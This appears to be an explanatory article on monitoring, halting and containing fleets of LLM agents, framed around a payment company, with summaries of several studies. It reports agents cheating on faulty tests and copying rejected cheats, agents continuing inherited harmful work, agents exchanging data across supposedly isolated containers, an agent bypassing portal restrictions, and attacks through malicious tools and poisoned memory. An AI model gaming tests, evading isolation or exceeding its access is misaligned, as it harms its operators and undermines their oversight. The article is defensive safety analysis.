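Agents can do harm even if halting them takes only 35 seconds. In that time, forty agents that each send 300 euros every ten seconds can make 140 payments, worth 42,000 euros. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a script it has already started. The company therefore still needs the gateway to enforce its payment rules.

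### Who may order a halt?

If any one monitor can halt the fleet, a single false order can stop all payments. Requiring orders from t+1 monitors prevents this, since at most t monitors send false orders.

The honest monitors must also be able to halt the fleet by themselves, since the liars may stay silent. A halt takes t+1 orders and there are at least n−t honest monitors, so n−t must be at least t+1, which means n must be at least 2t+1. With t = 2, a halt takes three orders and the company needs at least five monitors.

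This works only if all the honest monitors see the danger. If w monitors see it and t of them are liars, only w−t will order a halt. To guarantee t+1 orders, w must be at least 2t+1. Suppose the company has seven monitors, but only four see agent 7 copying the bank credentials. If two of the four are liars, the other two can't supply the three orders needed to halt the fleet. Lowering the threshold to two would let the liars halt it whenever they wanted.

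Monitors can share evidence of what an agent did. If a trusted server signs a record of the agent's actions, only t+1 monitors need to see it, as with signed payment records, provided their messages reach the other monitors in time.

As with votes on payments, the threshold must rise to t+e+1 if up to e honest monitors might raise the same false alarm. The company then needs at least 2t+e+1 monitors.

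Less disruptive responses can have lower thresholds. For example, the company could let each monitor pause the fleet for five minutes once a day. With t = 2, lying monitors could waste at most ten minutes a day, and an honest monitor would have five minutes to convince the others. After a full halt, a person could decide when to restart the fleet, because waiting costs money but doesn't let the agents do more harm.

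### How fast can misbehaviour spread?

Suppose agent 7 discovers that marking an invoice "urgent" skips the check for duplicates, and tells other agents. If each agent that adopts the trick gets three more to adopt it, 3 agents adopt it in the first step, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. With agent 7, that makes 40, so the trick could reach the whole fleet in three steps. In practice, the spread would slow as agents contacted others that already knew the trick.

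The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that each misbehaving agent converts. If R is below 1, the spread eventually dies out. Here R starts at 3, and stopping a share f of onward contacts reduces it to 3(1−f). This is below 1 only if f is more than two thirds.

| Share of contacts stopped | R | Average number of misbehaving agents, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | Can keep growing |
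| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The averages come from the formula 1/(1−R), which assumes a very large fleet.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI agents. In its simplest form, R = dq, where d is the number of agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before it recovers or someone contains it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. If an agent reaches six others an hour and half of them adopt its behaviour, the company has to contain it in less than 20 minutes on average to keep R below 1. The company also has to remove any notes the agent left, because other agents can still read them after that agent stops.

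A large fleet needs containment as well as prevention. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a new kind of misbehaviour, a fleet that takes a million actions a day has a 63% chance of at least one new kind starting each day.

Wu and colleagues tested adoption in 20 simulated workplace tasks. In one condition, the agent got a legitimate task. In another, it got a direct harmful request. In the third, it inherited a history in which a model with weakened safety training had accepted the same request and was about to carry it out. The agent was then told only to continue. The table shows how often it took the harmful action:

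| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts harmful work may still continue it. Harm seemed most likely when the history included a complete action ready to run. When the researchers cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended partway through text or reasoning. A company that moves work from one agent to another could pass on the facts and make the new agent request every action again.

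These percentages don't give a value for R. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and the researchers inserted the harmful history directly instead of letting another agent send it. They also didn't test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on.

### Agents copy cheats that reviewers reject

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on behaviour passing between agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

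When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions and see whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and the reviewer's decision still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents code that passes the faulty test.

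So if the payment company blocks agent 7's request but leaves it in a shared log, the trick may still spread. The company could keep the full record for auditors and hide it from other agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread, but hasn't run this test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early on. When one teammate had cheated and the record didn't show whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

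Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Copying the planted cheater can't explain all of this, because about 21 agents per network cheated in the first round, though only six could see the planted cheater's work. Seeing honest teammates fail may have contributed, since it raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The spread also depends heavily on the task, as none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

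Resetting a misbehaving agent may help contain it. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Choosing a resistant model may help even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so a company should test models on its own tasks.

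### Repairing agents instead of cutting them off

Removing the original attacker may not be enough if it has already misled other agents. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that treats attackers differently from the "infected" agents they mislead. The system reads the messages between agents and estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker or infected. It also uses the links between agents, because an infected agent should have an attacker or another infected agent as a neighbour. It then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent, and has a language model remove harmful content from infected agents' replies.

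The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of discussion, using GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that cuts suspected attackers' links:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

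INFA-Guard also worked in larger groups without retraining. It reduced the share from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. But it only matched G-Safeguard on mathematics problems, and with a Qwen model another defence did better against malicious tools.

The detector needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it needs at least one round of messages before it can act. An agent with bank access could do serious harm in that round. Replacing attackers with copies of one trusted agent also makes the group less diverse, so a single misleading invoice could fool more of its members.

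### What does isolation cost?

Cutting links between agents stops errors from spreading, but also stops the agents from correcting each other. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate when a network can have enough links for accuracy without so many that errors spread.

In their example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. To be right 90% of the time, it needs at least 16 neighbours. Each link gives an error 0.12 chances to spread on average, so:

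R = number of neighbours × 0.12 × chance of adopting the error

If the chance of adoption is one third, R stays below 1 with up to 24 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If the chance is two thirds, 16 neighbours give an R of 1.28, and no number of neighbours meets both. The company would then have to make its agents harder to mislead or correct errors faster.

The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, so it probably overstates how much extra links improve accuracy. The danger of extra links also depends on how agents use them. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, adding neighbours divides the same number of messages among more recipients, and R doesn't change.

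Niu and colleagues also tested groups of six agents running Grok 4.3. When they planted a false claim in one agent, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted it if each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 if each had four and 1.67 if each had five. But the agents were told to believe whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and they always did. A third of the neighbours adopted the claim because the researchers had given them less reliable sources, so we can learn little from the experiment about how easily agents believe errors in practice.

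Cutting every link would also block the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's results. The payment company could let agents send warnings in a fixed format, such as an invoice number and a reason from a list, while blocking free text. This would leave little room to describe a trick, though a misbehaving agent could still send false warnings.

A payment company also has to check that its isolation works. Wu and colleagues found that a popular testing tool connected two agents' separate containers to a shared network by default, which let the agents exchange data. Turning off the receiving container's network access blocked the exchange. The company could run a similar test by having one agent write a random code and checking whether an isolated agent can read it.

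### What if the agents belong to different owners?

If a supplier's agent sends harmful instructions to the payment company's agents, the company can't halt or reset that agent, but it can still block the agent's messages, cancel any access it has granted and hold payments to the supplier. Websites can also block visiting agents. In September 2026, TechSpot reported that Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's.

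One company's block may not stop the wider spread. If each misbehaving agent would otherwise convert three others, and half of those contacts go through services that block it, it still converts 1.5 on average and the behaviour keeps spreading. To bring that average below one and end the spread, the services that cooperate in blocking would have to carry more than two thirds of the contacts. Blocked agents might also return under new names or move to other services.

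Only the owner, or whoever runs the model, can stop the agent itself, so outsiders need a quick way to reach them. Outsiders can't count on the owner to contact them first. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, but the authorities heard about it only in September. The payment company could require its vendors and large suppliers to name someone who can halt their agents at any hour, and to confirm the halt within a fixed time. It should keep its own block in place until the halt is confirmed, because it can't check from outside whether the agent has stopped.
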